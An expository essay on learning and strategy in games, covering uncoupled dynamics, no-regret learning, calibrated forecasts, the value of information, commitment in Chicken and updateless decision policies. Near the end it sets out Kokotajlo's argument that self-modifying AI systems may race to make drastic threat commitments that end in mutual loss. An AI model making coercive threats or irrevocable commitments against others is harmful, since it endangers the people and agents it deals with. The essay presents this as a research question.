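One version of the proof uses a three-player game introduced by James Jordan. Ann wants her coin to differ from Bob's, Bob wants his to differ from Carol's, and Carol wants hers to differ from Ann's. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 0.5.

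Suppose Carol's payoffs change slightly, so that she is indifferent between heads and tails only when Ann shows heads with probability 0.51. In the new equilibrium, Ann shows heads with that probability and the others still mix evenly. A rule that leads to this equilibrium must keep Ann at 0.51 once the players reach it. But Ann's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also keep her at 0.51 in the original game when the others mix evenly. The same is true of any other probability close to 0.5. The rule therefore doesn't return Ann to 0.5 when only she has strayed from it, and the same argument applies to Bob and Carol.

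The players may still respond to one another's deviations, but these responses can't make them all converge to the equilibrium at an exponential rate. If every point in a small cloud of starting points around the equilibrium converged that way, the cloud's volume would have to shrink. But very close to the equilibrium, the volume changes at a rate equal to the sum of the players' responses to their own deviations, which is zero.

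Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest conditions for equilibrium require rational players to know their own payoffs and what the others will do. Players with an uncoupled rule can use the same information, so Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that reaching equilibrium is more demanding than being in it. Uncoupled rules do converge in some special families of games, such as those with exactly opposed interests, where players can work out their opponent's payoffs from their own.

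### When players may use everyone's payoffs

In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) drop the requirement that the rule be uncoupled. They consider any rule that moves the players continuously and without randomness from their current mixed strategies, and keeps them in place at every equilibrium. They call such a rule *Nash convergent* if some function of their strategies falls whenever the players are away from equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They prove that no rule is Nash convergent for a certain two-player game with three actions per player.

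The equilibria of this game form a closed loop. The space of all mixed strategies has no holes, so any loop in it can shrink continuously to a point. A thin tube around the loop of equilibria has a hole, like a ring doughnut, so the loop can't shrink to a point while staying inside the tube. A Nash-convergent rule would carry the whole space into this tube while leaving the loop fixed. If we shrank the loop to a point in the full space and applied the rule at every stage, the loop would also shrink to a point inside the tube. That is impossible, so no such rule exists.

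Such games are so rare that if payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of getting a game with a loop like this would be zero. In an ordinary game with separate equilibria, players can converge by choosing one equilibrium and moving straight towards it. Milionis and colleagues also prove a version for approximate equilibria that applies to games that are less rare, but it requires the stronger assumption that the rule leaves players at rest at every approximate equilibrium.

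Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the theorem also depends on its demanding definition of convergence. If play only has to end at some equilibrium from every starting point, the straight-line rule works even in the game with the loop. But the players must already know an equilibrium to use the rule, and computer scientists have no efficient way to find one in general. Finding one is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, and most researchers doubt that every problem in the class can be solved efficiently.

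Biggar and colleagues show that computing even a single step of the straight-line rule is as hard as computing an equilibrium. The direction of movement at one point determines the line the rule follows, and they give an efficient method for finding any equilibrium on a given line. An efficient way to compute the direction would therefore give an efficient way to find an equilibrium.

Researchers conjecture that no learning rule with efficiently computable steps can converge to equilibrium in every game, even over an enormous number of steps, unless all PPAD problems are easy. They prove a similar result for rules that come with an efficiently computable "height", again assuming that certain classes of problems differ in difficulty. The general conjecture remains open. They also show that it will be hard to prove by the usual method of treating the rule as a black box, because a prover could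 query a convergent rule as often as time allows without learning anything useful about where the equilibria are.

### Random search and its cost

Players who sometimes choose at random can reach equilibrium without knowing each other's payoffs. Suppose that in repeated Chicken, Ann and Bob each repeat their last action if it was a best response to what the other did, and otherwise toss a coin. If both swerved or both went straight, both toss coins. Each round of tosses has a one-half chance of producing an equilibrium, so they need two rounds on average. They then stay at that equilibrium, because each is best-responding. Without the coin tosses, drivers who always best-respond to the previous round can get stuck in a cycle of both swerving and then both going straight.

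*Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) lists several uncoupled random rules that lead to Nash equilibrium in every finite game, including one that Hart and Mas-Colell found in 2006. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the impossibility paper, explains that Hart and Mas-Colell's rule doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem because the rule is random and reaches approximate equilibria.

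These rules can be extremely slow. The crudest rule repeatedly jumps to a random combination of strategies. Milionis and colleagues note that this eventually comes as close to an equilibrium as we like, but takes exponential time. If twenty players have two actions each and only one combination is an equilibrium, a random jump finds it about once in a million tries.

Cleverer search can help in particular games, but it can't be fast in every game if equilibria are as hard to compute as researchers believe. If players following some simple rule always reached equilibrium quickly, we could find equilibria quickly by simulating the players. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) uses this argument to motivate a different goal for learners, which is to have little regret.

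### Regret

A player's *external regret* is how much better the best single action would have done than the player's actual choices, if the others had made the same moves. After *n* rounds, the average regret is

(1/*n*) × [the total payoff of the best fixed action − the player's total payoff].

*Swap regret* is more demanding. For each action Ann has used, it includes how much more she would have earned by replacing that action with the best single alternative in every round where she used it. Her swap regret is the sum of these gains. A rule is *no-regret* if average external regret tends to zero whatever the others do, and *no-swap-regret* if the same holds for average swap regret.

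No deterministic rule is no-regret. In matching pennies, an opponent can follow the contrary strategy from the diagonal argument and make Ann lose every round, so her average payoff is −1. If she had played the better of the two sides every round, she would have won at least half of them, for an average payoff of at least 0. Her average regret is therefore at least 1.

*Regret matching*, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, avoids this by randomizing. In its simplest form, a player keeps a running total of the regret for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive totals. If no total is positive, the player can choose in any way, here by tossing a coin. The table shows one possible run of three rounds of Chicken in which both drivers use the rule.

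| Round | Chance that each swerves | Ann / Bob | Payoffs | Ann's regret totals (swerve, straight) | Bob's regret totals (swerve, straight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | swerve / swerve | 6, 6 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | straight / straight | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 2/3 | swerve / straight | 2, 7 | 2, −1 | 1, 1 |

In round 1, both drivers swerve and earn 6. Each would have earned 7 by going straight, so both go straight in round 2 and crash. Each earns 0 but would have earned 2 by swerving. Each driver's missed gains now total 2 for swerving and 1 for going straight, so each swerves with probability 2/3 in round 3. Ann swerves and Bob goes straight. Ann would have earned 2 less by going straight, so her total for going straight falls to −1, and she will certainly swerve in round 4. Bob would have earned 1 less by swerving, so his two totals are now equal, and he will swerve with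 probability 1/2.

To see why regret stays small, consider Ann before round 3, with totals of 2 for swerving and 1 for going straight. Suppose that going straight would earn *d* more than swerving in this round. With probability 2/3 she swerves, and her total for going straight rises by *d*. With probability 1/3 she goes straight, and her total for swerving falls by *d*. If we weight these changes by the current totals, they cancel:

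1 × (2/3)*d* − 2 × (1/3)*d* = 0.

This is true whatever Bob does, as long as he can't see the result of her random choice in advance, so the sum of the squares of her positive totals grows by at most *d*² per round on average. In Chicken, *d* is never more than 2 in size, so after *n* rounds the expected sum is at most 4*n* and her expected average regret is at most 2/√*n*, which is 0.02 after 10,000 rounds.

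Other rules, such as *exponential weights*, cope well with many actions. Each round, this rule multiplies each action's weight by a factor that grows with the payoff the action would have earned. By Hartline's bound, a player with a thousand actions can bring average regret below 5 percent of the payoff range in about 11,000 rounds, provided the player learns after each round what every action would have earned. Players who see only the payoff of the action they chose must also use some rounds to experiment, and the best bound Hartline cites for this case requires about 19 million rounds.

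Low regret can still mean low payoffs, because the definition of regret holds the other players' moves constant. Suppose Bob plays grim trigger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If Ann always cooperates, Bob does too, and she gets 3 per round. Defecting against those same moves would have earned her 5, so her average regret is 2. To follow a no-regret rule, Ann must therefore defect in almost every round. Bob then defects too, and Ann ends up with about 1 per round and almost no regret.

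### From low regret to equilibrium

Regret determines whether Ann and Bob's record of play is a correlated equilibrium, which they could also reach with a device that gives private recommendations. Suppose a mediator picks one of their past rounds at random and privately tells each player to repeat their own action from that round. If neither has any swap regret, neither can gain by replacing one recommended action with another, so the record is a correlated equilibrium. If they merely have no external regret, it is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player gains by choosing a fixed action before hearing the recommendation. Hartline proves the converse of both statements. As the players' average regret tends to zero, the record comes closer to satisfying the corresponding equilibrium conditions.

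A variant of rock-paper-scissors from Hartline's review shows the difference. A win scores 1, a loss −1, and a tie −6 for both players. Suppose that Ann plays scissors and Bob paper in half the rounds, and Ann plays paper and Bob scissors in the other half. Ann averages 0. She would also have averaged 0 with rock in every round, and much less with only paper or only scissors because of the ties, so she has no external regret. But whenever she played paper, she lost to scissors. Playing rock in those rounds instead would have raised her average to 1, so her average swap regret is 1, and the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one.

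*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that when a player has only two actions, a rule with no external regret also has no swap regret. Two drivers who use regret matching in Chicken therefore approach the set of correlated equilibria, and in the long run they crash in at most a fifth of the rounds. When there are more actions, a method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour turns any rule with no external regret into one with no swap regret. It runs a separate copy of the rule for each action, and each copy handles the rounds in which the player uses that action.

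These guarantees concern the record as a whole, and play itself may never settle. If Ann and Bob take turns best-responding in the rock-paper-scissors variant, they cycle forever through the six combinations without a tie. Each combination occurs equally often, and the record approaches a correlated equilibrium even though one of them always wants to change their last move.

Both no-regret and no-swap-regret rules can be uncoupled, so players can reach correlated equilibrium with information that isn't enough to guarantee Nash equilibrium in Hart and Mas-Colell's class. Hart and Mas-Colell half-seriously suggest a "Coordination Conservation Law" that requires some coordination in either the equilibrium or the process that leads to it. In correlated equilibrium the players' actions can be coordinated, and their shared history serves as the correlating device.

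### Calibrated forecasts

Forecasts have a similar guarantee. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as predicted. If Ann is calibrated, Bob shows heads in about 70 percent of the rounds in which she gave heads a probability of 70 percent.

David Oakes and Philip Dawid each showed in 1985 that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated against every opponent. This is because Bob can use the contrary strategy, so that heads comes up whenever Ann's forecast is low and never when it is high.

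In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated against any opponent who can't see each forecast before choosing. In one method, Ann forecasts only whole percentages and keeps a record for each. If the percentage of heads after some forecast equals that forecast, she can use it. Otherwise, she finds two neighbouring forecasts, say 49 and 50 percent, with too many heads after the lower one and too few after the higher one. She chooses randomly between them, with probabilities that make the expected corrections to the two records almost cancel out, whatever Bob does. With a finer scale, she can make the remaining error as small as she likes.

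Calibration is much weaker than accurate prediction. Suppose Bob alternates between heads and tails. If Ann forecasts a 50 percent chance of heads in every round, she is perfectly calibrated, though anyone who noticed the pattern could predict Bob's every choice. Calibration only requires each forecast to match the average outcome over the rounds in which Ann made it, so she doesn't have to find patterns within those rounds.

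Foster and Vohra also showed that if all players best-respond to calibrated forecasts of one another, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. When Ann forecasts a 70 percent chance of heads, she chooses the best action against that forecast. Because her forecasts are calibrated, heads come up in about 70 percent of those rounds. She would therefore have gained almost nothing by playing another action in all of them, which means she has almost no swap regret.

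### Opponents who know the rule

If Ann knows that Bob uses a no-regret rule, she can plan ahead and take advantage of it. Deng and colleagues show that she can get almost her leader payoff on average if none of Bob's actions is weakly dominated. She commits to her best leader strategy, adjusted slightly so that Bob has a single best response, and waits for him to learn that response. In Chicken, she goes straight in every round. Bob learns to swerve, and she gets 7 per round while he gets 2.

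Ann can sometimes do even better against many common no-regret rules. Deng and colleagues prove this with the game below, where we have set one small payoff to 0.1. Each cell gives Ann's payoff first.

| Ann's action | Bob: Left | Bob: Middle | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Ann would like to play Down while Bob plays Right. But if she commits to Down with probability above 1/2, Bob prefers Middle, so her leader payoff is only 0.

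Now suppose Bob always chooses the action that would have earned the most so far, which is roughly what exponential weights does. Ann plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. After the first half, Left would have earned Bob a total of 50, Right 0 and Middle −500, so he is playing Left. Once Ann switches, the total for Left falls by 1 per round, and after 50 rounds Bob moves to Right. He stays there for the remaining 450 rounds because it takes all that time for Middle's earlier losses to be made up. Ann earns 2 in each of those rounds, for an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

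Bob ends with no external regret, because his total payoff is 0 and no fixed action would have earned more. But if he had played Middle in the 450 rounds where he played Right, he would have earned 1 more in each of them, so his average swap regret is 0.45.

If Bob learns by a no-swap-regret rule, Ann can't average noticeably more than her leader payoff. Deng and colleagues prove this by grouping the rounds by Bob's action. If he has almost no swap regret, each action must be nearly a best response to the mixture Ann played in that group. She could have committed to that mixture as a leader, so she can't average noticeably more than her leader payoff in any group. For a learner without low swap regret, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows how to build a game in which the opponent gains well over the leader payoff.

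The protection may not take effect for a long time. In an example of Hartline's, the leader gets 1 if she plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets a small payoff, say 0.01, for playing Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. The leader payoff is 0, but while the learner's average swap regret can still be as high as 0.01, the leader may get 1 in every round.

The planner's guarantee is weaker against several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which she gets less than her leader payoff, because the learners can settle on a correlated equilibrium between themselves that is bad for her.

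### Why a player might refuse to learn

If Bob has low swap regret, Ann's best long-run reply is to play her leader strategy in every round, according to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024). She may therefore do better by not learning. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that two no-swap-regret learners both want to keep learning only if each already gets close to their leader payoff. In Chicken, each driver's leader payoff is 7, but no combination of actions gives the two drivers more than 12 in total. At least one driver would therefore gain by switching to "always go straight" if the other kept learning.

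Schipper finds the same problem with every uncoupled rule that leads to Nash equilibrium in all finite games. His example, retold here with two firms choosing how much to produce, uses two games that differ only in Ann's payoffs from a large output.

| Ann's output / Bob's output | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Medium / small | 16, 12 | 16, 12 |
| Medium / medium | 13, 13 | 13, 13 |
| Large / small | 17, 7 | 15, 7 |
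| Large / medium | 14, 6 | 9, 6 |

In the first game, a large output is always better for Ann, and Bob's best response is a small one. In the second game, a medium output is always better for her, and Bob's best response is also medium, so each gets 13. Bob's payoffs are the same in both games and his rule doesn't use Ann's, so if she behaves in the second game as she would in the first, he ends up with a small output. She then gets 15 instead of 13, and he gets 7. Schipper calls this *strategic teaching*.

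He concludes that no uncoupled rule can both lead to equilibrium in every finite game and be a best response to itself when payoffs are averaged over all these games. The same is true if the rule only has to lead to correlated equilibrium, so low swap regret doesn't remove the incentive to teach. Some classes of games are exceptions, such as those in which one outcome is better for both players than any other.

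Teaching requires more knowledge than learning, since Ann has to know how Bob will respond to a large output to tell whether imitating the other game is worthwhile. Schipper concedes that players who can't work out how to play a game may also be unable to choose the best way of learning it. But some people do teach, as in an experiment he describes where people repeatedly chose quantities against a computer that always best-responded to their previous choice. If both sides had followed that rule, they would have reached equilibrium. One subject instead repeated a cycle of four quantities and earned more on average than the leader payoff.

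## When being informed or predictable is a disadvantage

In the game of chicken, a driver who adjusts to the other driver's past moves can end up swerving forever against one who never adjusts. A driver who simply sees the other's move before choosing can do just as badly, so the problem isn't limited to agents that learn. It never arises for an agent who faces only nature.

### Free evidence and the lone agent

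In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a note on the value of evidence. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering a puzzle raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. If a probability is just a relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, a horse's chance of winning given one fact about the race is as correct as its chance given fifty, and it isn't clear why a bettor should prefer the one based on more facts. Good proved that an agent who maximizes expected payoff never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing.

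Suppose an early crop earns a farmer 10 if there is no late frost and 0 if there is, while a late crop earns 6 either way. The chance of frost is 1/2. Without a forecast, the farmer plants late and gets 6. With a free, perfect forecast, the farmer plants early in frost-free years and late in the others, and averages 8. A poor forecast that only moves the chance of frost to 45 or 55 percent doesn't help, because planting late is better in both cases.

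The general proof compares two quantities. Write *P*(*E*) for the probability of an observation *E*, and *U*(*A* | *E*) for the expected payoff of action *A* given that observation. Then

Σ *P*(*E*) × max *U*(*A* | *E*) ≥ max Σ *P*(*E*) × *U*(*A* | *E*),

where the sums run over the possible observations and the maxima over the actions. On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best action for each observation. On the right, the agent picks one action to cover all of them. An agent who has looked can still take the action it would have taken blind, so looking can't lower its expected payoff. Looking raises it unless a single action is best whatever the agent sees. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had left a similar proof in an unpublished note.

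The proof of Good's theorem assumes that looking at evidence changes only what the agent knows. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* collects cases where this assumption fails. Someone who reads a plot summary before choosing a crime novel learns who the villain is, which spoils the book. In another case, a psychologist has predicted which of two boxes Ann would pick on a whim and has put a dollar in that box. If Ann follows her whim, she gets the dollar. Suppose she first reads a note that names the right box with 90 percent reliability. If she follows causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects, she will pick the box named in the note and can expect only 90 cents. She does worse because she benefits from being predictable and reading the note makes her less predictable.

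### A driver who is known to be watching

Suppose Ann and Bob play Chicken, and Bob knows that Ann will see his move before she chooses hers. She will swerve if he goes straight and go straight if he swerves. Bob gets 7 by going straight and 2 by swerving, so he goes straight. Ann then gets 2, whereas her expected payoff would be 14/3 in the mixed equilibrium of the game where she can't see his move. Good's proof holds the probabilities of the observations fixed, but here Bob's move depends on whether Ann can observe it.

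Suppose that Ann watches in secret, and Bob still swerves with probability 2/3. She gets 7 when he swerves and 2 when he doesn't, for an average of 16/3, or about 5.33. Seeing his move therefore raises her average by 2/3, as Good's theorem leads us to expect. If Bob knows she is watching, her average falls by 10/3, to 2. His belief that she will see his move would hurt her even if it were false, because he would still go straight and she could do no better than swerve.

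Bob doesn't need to be sure that Ann is watching. Let *r* be the probability he assigns to her watching. The worst case for going straight is that Ann also goes straight when she isn't watching. Even then, going straight earns him 7*r* on average and swerving earns him 2. If *r* is above 2/7, he should go straight whatever he thinks Ann would do when she isn't watching.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected to the usual way of showing that information can hurt, which is to compare the equilibria of two different games. He argued that both situations should be parts of one larger game with incomplete information, and proved that a player whose information alone improves is then never worse off in equilibrium. In Chicken, if chance decides whether Ann sees Bob's move and Bob isn't told the result, Bob has to behave the same way in both cases. Ann therefore does at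 least as well when she sees his move as when she doesn't. This confirms that the harm comes from others knowing that a player is informed. Neyman's result is less useful to a driver deciding whether to mount a camera that everyone can see, because she is choosing between two different games.

Players can also be worse off for knowing a fact about the world rather than the other player's move. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) retells an example in which two players, Ann and Bob, guess whether a card is red or black. Bob hears Ann's guess before he makes his own. If they guess the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, Bob picks the one Ann didn't, and each gets $3 on average. When both know it, both guess correctly and each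 gets only $2.

If only Ann knows the colour and Bob doesn't know she does, he contradicts her guess and she gets $6. If he knows she is informed, he copies her guess and she gets $2. Ann would therefore pay to learn the colour secretly, but she would also pay to avoid learning it publicly.

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are an exception. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, note that extra information can never lower a player's equilibrium payoff in these games. In matching pennies, if Ann sees Bob's coin first, she wins every round, even if Bob knows she has seen it. In any zero-sum game, a player's equilibrium payoff is the amount that player can secure against every opponent. Ann can still secure her original payoff by ignoring her new information, however Bob responds to her having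 it. In Chicken, she can secure only 2 of her 14/3 payoff. The rest depends on Bob being willing to swerve, and he no longer is when he knows that she will adapt to him.

Information is also harmless when interests coincide closely enough. In Hi-Lo, Bob chooses High if he knows that Ann will see his choice, and both get 2. Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues (2003) generalize this to games where, given the players' information, one possible combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other. Some equilibrium then gives the players those payoffs, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. They also show that if the possible payoffs include no such combination, some game with those payoffs has a player who would prefer less information.

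### Commitment

Bob gains from Ann seeing his move because it is already fixed when she chooses. This advantage is the source of the leader payoff and is central to Schelling's theory of bargaining.

To commit to going straight, Ann must make swerving impossible or worse for her than going straight. Saying "I will go straight" does neither. Suppose she deposits money with a third party and forfeits it if she swerves. If Bob goes straight, swerving would otherwise earn her 2 more than crashing, so the deposit must be worth more than 2 to her. Going straight is then her best action whatever Bob does, so he swerves, and she gets 7 without losing the deposit. The third party must be willing to keep her money if she swerves, and must refuse to return it even if both drivers ask. If they could cancel the deposit as they approached each other, it wouldn't persuade Bob that she will go straight.

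Committing also helps only if the other driver sees it. If Ann throws out her steering wheel unnoticed and Bob still swerves with probability 2/3, her expected payoff is 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, the same as before. Bob can therefore defend himself by making sure that he can't see what she does and that she knows this, since she then gains nothing by committing.

| Situation in Chicken | What Bob does | Ann's expected payoff |
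|---|---|---|
| Neither driver sees anything | Swerves with probability 2/3 | 4.67 |
| Ann secretly sees Bob's move | Swerves with probability 2/3 | 5.33 |
| Bob knows that Ann will see his move | Goes straight | 2 |
| Ann commits to going straight, unseen | Swerves with probability 2/3 | 4.67 |
| Bob sees Ann commit to going straight | Swerves | 7 |
| Both commit to going straight, unseen | Goes straight | 0 |

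The ability to commit can hurt both drivers when both have it. Suppose each must decide whether to throw out the wheel before seeing whether the other has. If only one does, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both do, they crash and each gets 0. If neither does, they play the mixed equilibrium and each expects 14/3, or about 4.67. The decision to commit is then also a game of Chicken. Let *w* be the probability that the other driver keeps the wheel. Throwing it out gives an expected 7*w*, and keeping it gives 2(1 − *w*) + (14/3)*w*. These are equal when *w* is 6/13, or about 0.46. In the mixed equilibrium of this larger game, each driver commits more than half the time and expects about 3.23 instead of 4.67. The chance of a crash rises from 11 percent to 31 percent.

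### McClennen and Gibbard on being foreseen

Perhaps rational players don't need a visible commitment, because each can work out what the other will decide. McClennen (1992), in *The theory of rationality for ideal games*, and Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, disagreed about what follows if players can do this. In standard game theory arguments, a player assumes that the other player will have foreseen its final conclusion, whatever that is. Gibbard calls this the *Mutual Predictability Assumption*.

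McClennen thought that assuming each player will have foreseen the other's decision leads to an absurd rule. Suppose Ann and Bob are playing Chicken. If Bob will have foreseen whatever Ann decides, she might rate each action by her payoff when he responds to it. Swerving is then worth 2, because he would go straight, and going straight is worth 7, because he would swerve. She goes straight, Bob reasons the same way, and they crash. McClennen concluded that the assumption must be wrong.

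Gibbard agreed that the rule is absurd but denied that it follows. He distinguished two conditionals. Ann may reasonably accept "if I am going to go straight, then Bob expects it", because she thinks they will both find the right answer, whatever it is. But she can't conclude "if I were to go straight, Bob would expect it". If the right answer is to swerve, Bob expects her to swerve, and he would be wrong if she went straight.

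He gives a parallel case with no opponent. A man who is slow but reliable at arithmetic has won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect them only if he marks the correct total on a multiple-choice test. Before he has done the sum, he can correctly think that if he is going to mark $130, the total is $130. But marking $130 for that reason would be wishful thinking, because his mark can't change the total.

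On Gibbard's account, a strategy is rational only if, once the other player makes the best reply to it, no alternative would do better against that reply. In Chicken, going straight and swerving both pass this test, because each is the best reply to the other. So the drivers, Ann and Bob, needn't crash just because each can predict the other, but Ann can't work out from this predictability alone which of the two actions Bob has foreseen.

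Gibbard also thought that players may not have to be predictable, for reasons he credited to McClennen. Players are predictable only if their situation and rationality together determine what they do. If the correct theory of rationality allows more than one choice, Bob can know everything about Ann's situation, know that she is rational and still not know what she will do.

Even with full access to each other's reasoning, two agents may be unable to predict each other. Gibbard imagines two robots that play ampeh, a Ghanaian jumping game with the same structure as matching pennies. They don't randomize, and each can read the other's program. They can't both predict each other in time, because then both would win, and only one can. Adapting an argument by David Lewis and Jane Richardson, Gibbard infers that no program is an ideally powerful reasoner, because every program could be predicted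 by a more powerful one.

The exchange also bears on McClennen's view that choosing among other agents needs its own kind of rationality. Gibbard imagines a gene that makes smoking cause cancer and also makes people reckless enough to smoke. Deciding to smoke is then evidence of having the gene, which is a reason not to smoke, while deciding not to smoke is evidence that smoking would be safe. This is the same instability as in matching pennies, even though the smoker has no opponent. Gibbard concluded that the important distinction is between choices that are evidence about things they can't affect and choices that aren't.

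His reply to McClennen assumes that Ann's choice doesn't influence what Bob expects. But if Bob forms his expectation by studying how she makes decisions, then how she makes them influences what he expects. It could then be true that he would swerve if she were the kind of driver who always goes straight, and she would have a reason to become that kind of driver before he finishes studying her.

### The race to commit

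Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this reason can push agents into committing much too early. He is mainly concerned with future AI systems that can rewrite their own code, but the argument applies to any agents that meet its premises:

1. The agents choose only by expected consequences. They give in to a credible threat when resisting would cost more, however the threat arose, and they make threats when they expect others to give in.
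2. An agent that commits before learning of the other's commitment can make the other adapt to it.
3. Agents learn about each other by thinking as well as by watching. "Before" therefore refers to the order in which they find things out, which may differ from the order on a clock.
4. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought much about the others, when it is most likely to overlook something.

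If several agents act on this reason, their commitments may be incompatible. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One calculates fair shares with the Nash bargaining solution, and the other with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When Ann and a risk-averse Bob divided $100, the first solution gave her about $66.70 and the second gave him about $38.20. If each has committed to accept no less, their demands add up to almost $105 and they both get nothing, although each demand is fair according to a respectable theory.

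The first premise may not hold even for agents that care only about consequences. Someone who gives in to a threat invites more threats, so resisting may have better consequences. Kokotajlo grants that such effects on reputation are decisive in most ordinary circumstances. He expects them to be weaker when the stakes are very high, or when an agent doesn't believe that others around it would exploit its weakness. He also thinks AI systems could make more drastic and more credible commitments than people can, because they could change their own code.

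There is another gap between the second premise and the conclusion. Racing to commit is worthwhile only if enough other agents are still willing to find out about the commitment, and the argument gives every agent a reason to refuse. Kokotajlo describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

### Updateless policies

To avoid exploitation, an agent could settle its whole plan in advance by adopting an *updateless* policy, which it chooses from its prior and doesn't revise when it learns more. The standard example is a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, a reliable predictor pays Ann $1,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay $100 on heads. Once she has seen heads, paying only loses her $100. But before the toss, the policy of paying on heads has an expected value of $1,000/2 − $100/2 = $450, while refusing has an expected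 value of zero, so an updateless Ann pays.

An updateless agent can still take in information, and its policy can respond to that information as much as its prior recommends, for example "go straight, unless Bob's brakes have failed". Defenders of updatelessness, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, therefore deny that it means refusing to learn. In their view, it protects an agent from being harmed by information, because learning something never makes the agent abandon a plan that was worth having.

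Ann has to decide which information should affect her plan. The more her action depends on what she learns about Bob, the better she can avoid a crash, but the more Bob can gain by giving her something to respond to. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't avoid this tradeoff. If that decision depends on what she has learned, Bob can influence it just as he could have influenced her action, and if it doesn't, she is still relying on her prior. Restricting the policy to empirical facts and letting Ann revise it freely after further reasoning doesn't remove the problem either, because reasoning can also reveal what Bob will do.

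The best policy thus depends on the prior, and agents with different information may have incompatible priors. In the version of Chicken where both drivers can throw out the wheel, suppose each thinks the other will keep it with probability 0.6. Each then expects 4.2 from throwing out the wheel and 3.6 from keeping it, so both throw it out and get 0. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes the more general point that two updateless agents who each avoid responding to the other's demands are again playing simultaneous Chicken.

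One reply is to commit only in part. Under *open-minded updatelessness*, an agent keeps to its policy unless it discovers a consideration it had never thought of. It then revises the policy as a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent some blunders. If Bob made an incompatible demand only because he had never heard of the Nash solution, he can correct it once he learns of that solution. But if he understood the alternatives and still preferred not to let his demand depend on Ann's, being open-minded doesn't change his incentive.

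### Proposals for avoiding conflict

Ann could choose her policy based on which policy it encourages Bob to adopt. If she always swerves when she learns that his policy is to go straight, she rewards him for that policy. If instead she swerves exactly when his policy is to swerve, he gets 6 by swerving and 0 by going straight. This works only if Bob can examine her policy before he fixes his own and wants the outcome she is aiming for. If he has already committed to going straight, her policy leads to a crash.

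A related suggestion is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni thinks this solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt the same approach, or if the other agent responds to the policy as well as it can. He doubts that either condition will hold. Agents may have to bargain before they are capable enough to agree on a method, and even those that share a decision theory may differ in their evidence and in how they model the situation. An agent also can't be very confident that others will adapt to its policy if it refuses to adapt to theirs for fear of exploitation.

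Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help. When two agents want the same outcome and lack only a way to trust each other, better technology for verifying promises may be enough. When they want different outcomes, becoming better at finding a compromise also means becoming better at holding out for more. DiGiovanni also points out that rational agents may fight even though fighting harms them. In the example with the 0.6 priors, both drivers made the best choice by their own estimates. He still thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and objects only to the claim that they must.

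Other proposals reduce the harm from disagreement. Yudkowsky suggested that each side start by offering the outcome it considers fair, then make a series of offers that are each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side too. If their ideas of fairness aren't too far apart, they reach an agreement that wastes some value but is better than a fight, and neither gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness. DiGiovanni objects that Bob may refuse to take part. If he is confident that Ann would otherwise back down, he may fear that a safer procedure will encourage her to demand more. She could promise not to, but he would have to verify how she would have behaved without the procedure, which may be harder than verifying other commitments.

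Padding the cars in Chicken shows why he might worry. Suppose it raises the payoff of a crash from 0 to 1 for each driver. If they drove as before, each would expect 14/3 + 1/9, or about 4.78. But padding makes going straight less risky, so in the new mixed equilibrium each driver swerves only half the time and expects 4, down from 14/3 without padding.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's *safe Pareto improvements* are designed to avoid this reaction. People send representatives to play a game for them and can jointly change the representatives' instructions. A change is safe if it leaves nobody worse off than under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played the original game. For example, Ann and Bob could pad their cars and tell their drivers to choose exactly as they would have without the padding. They don't have to agree on who should swerve, and both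 gain whenever the drivers would have crashed. DiGiovanni says this is the closest thing he knows of to a solution that more capable agents could use, though not a complete one. The drivers must still be able to show that the padding hasn't made them bolder.

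## Agents who reason alike or can read each other's decision rules

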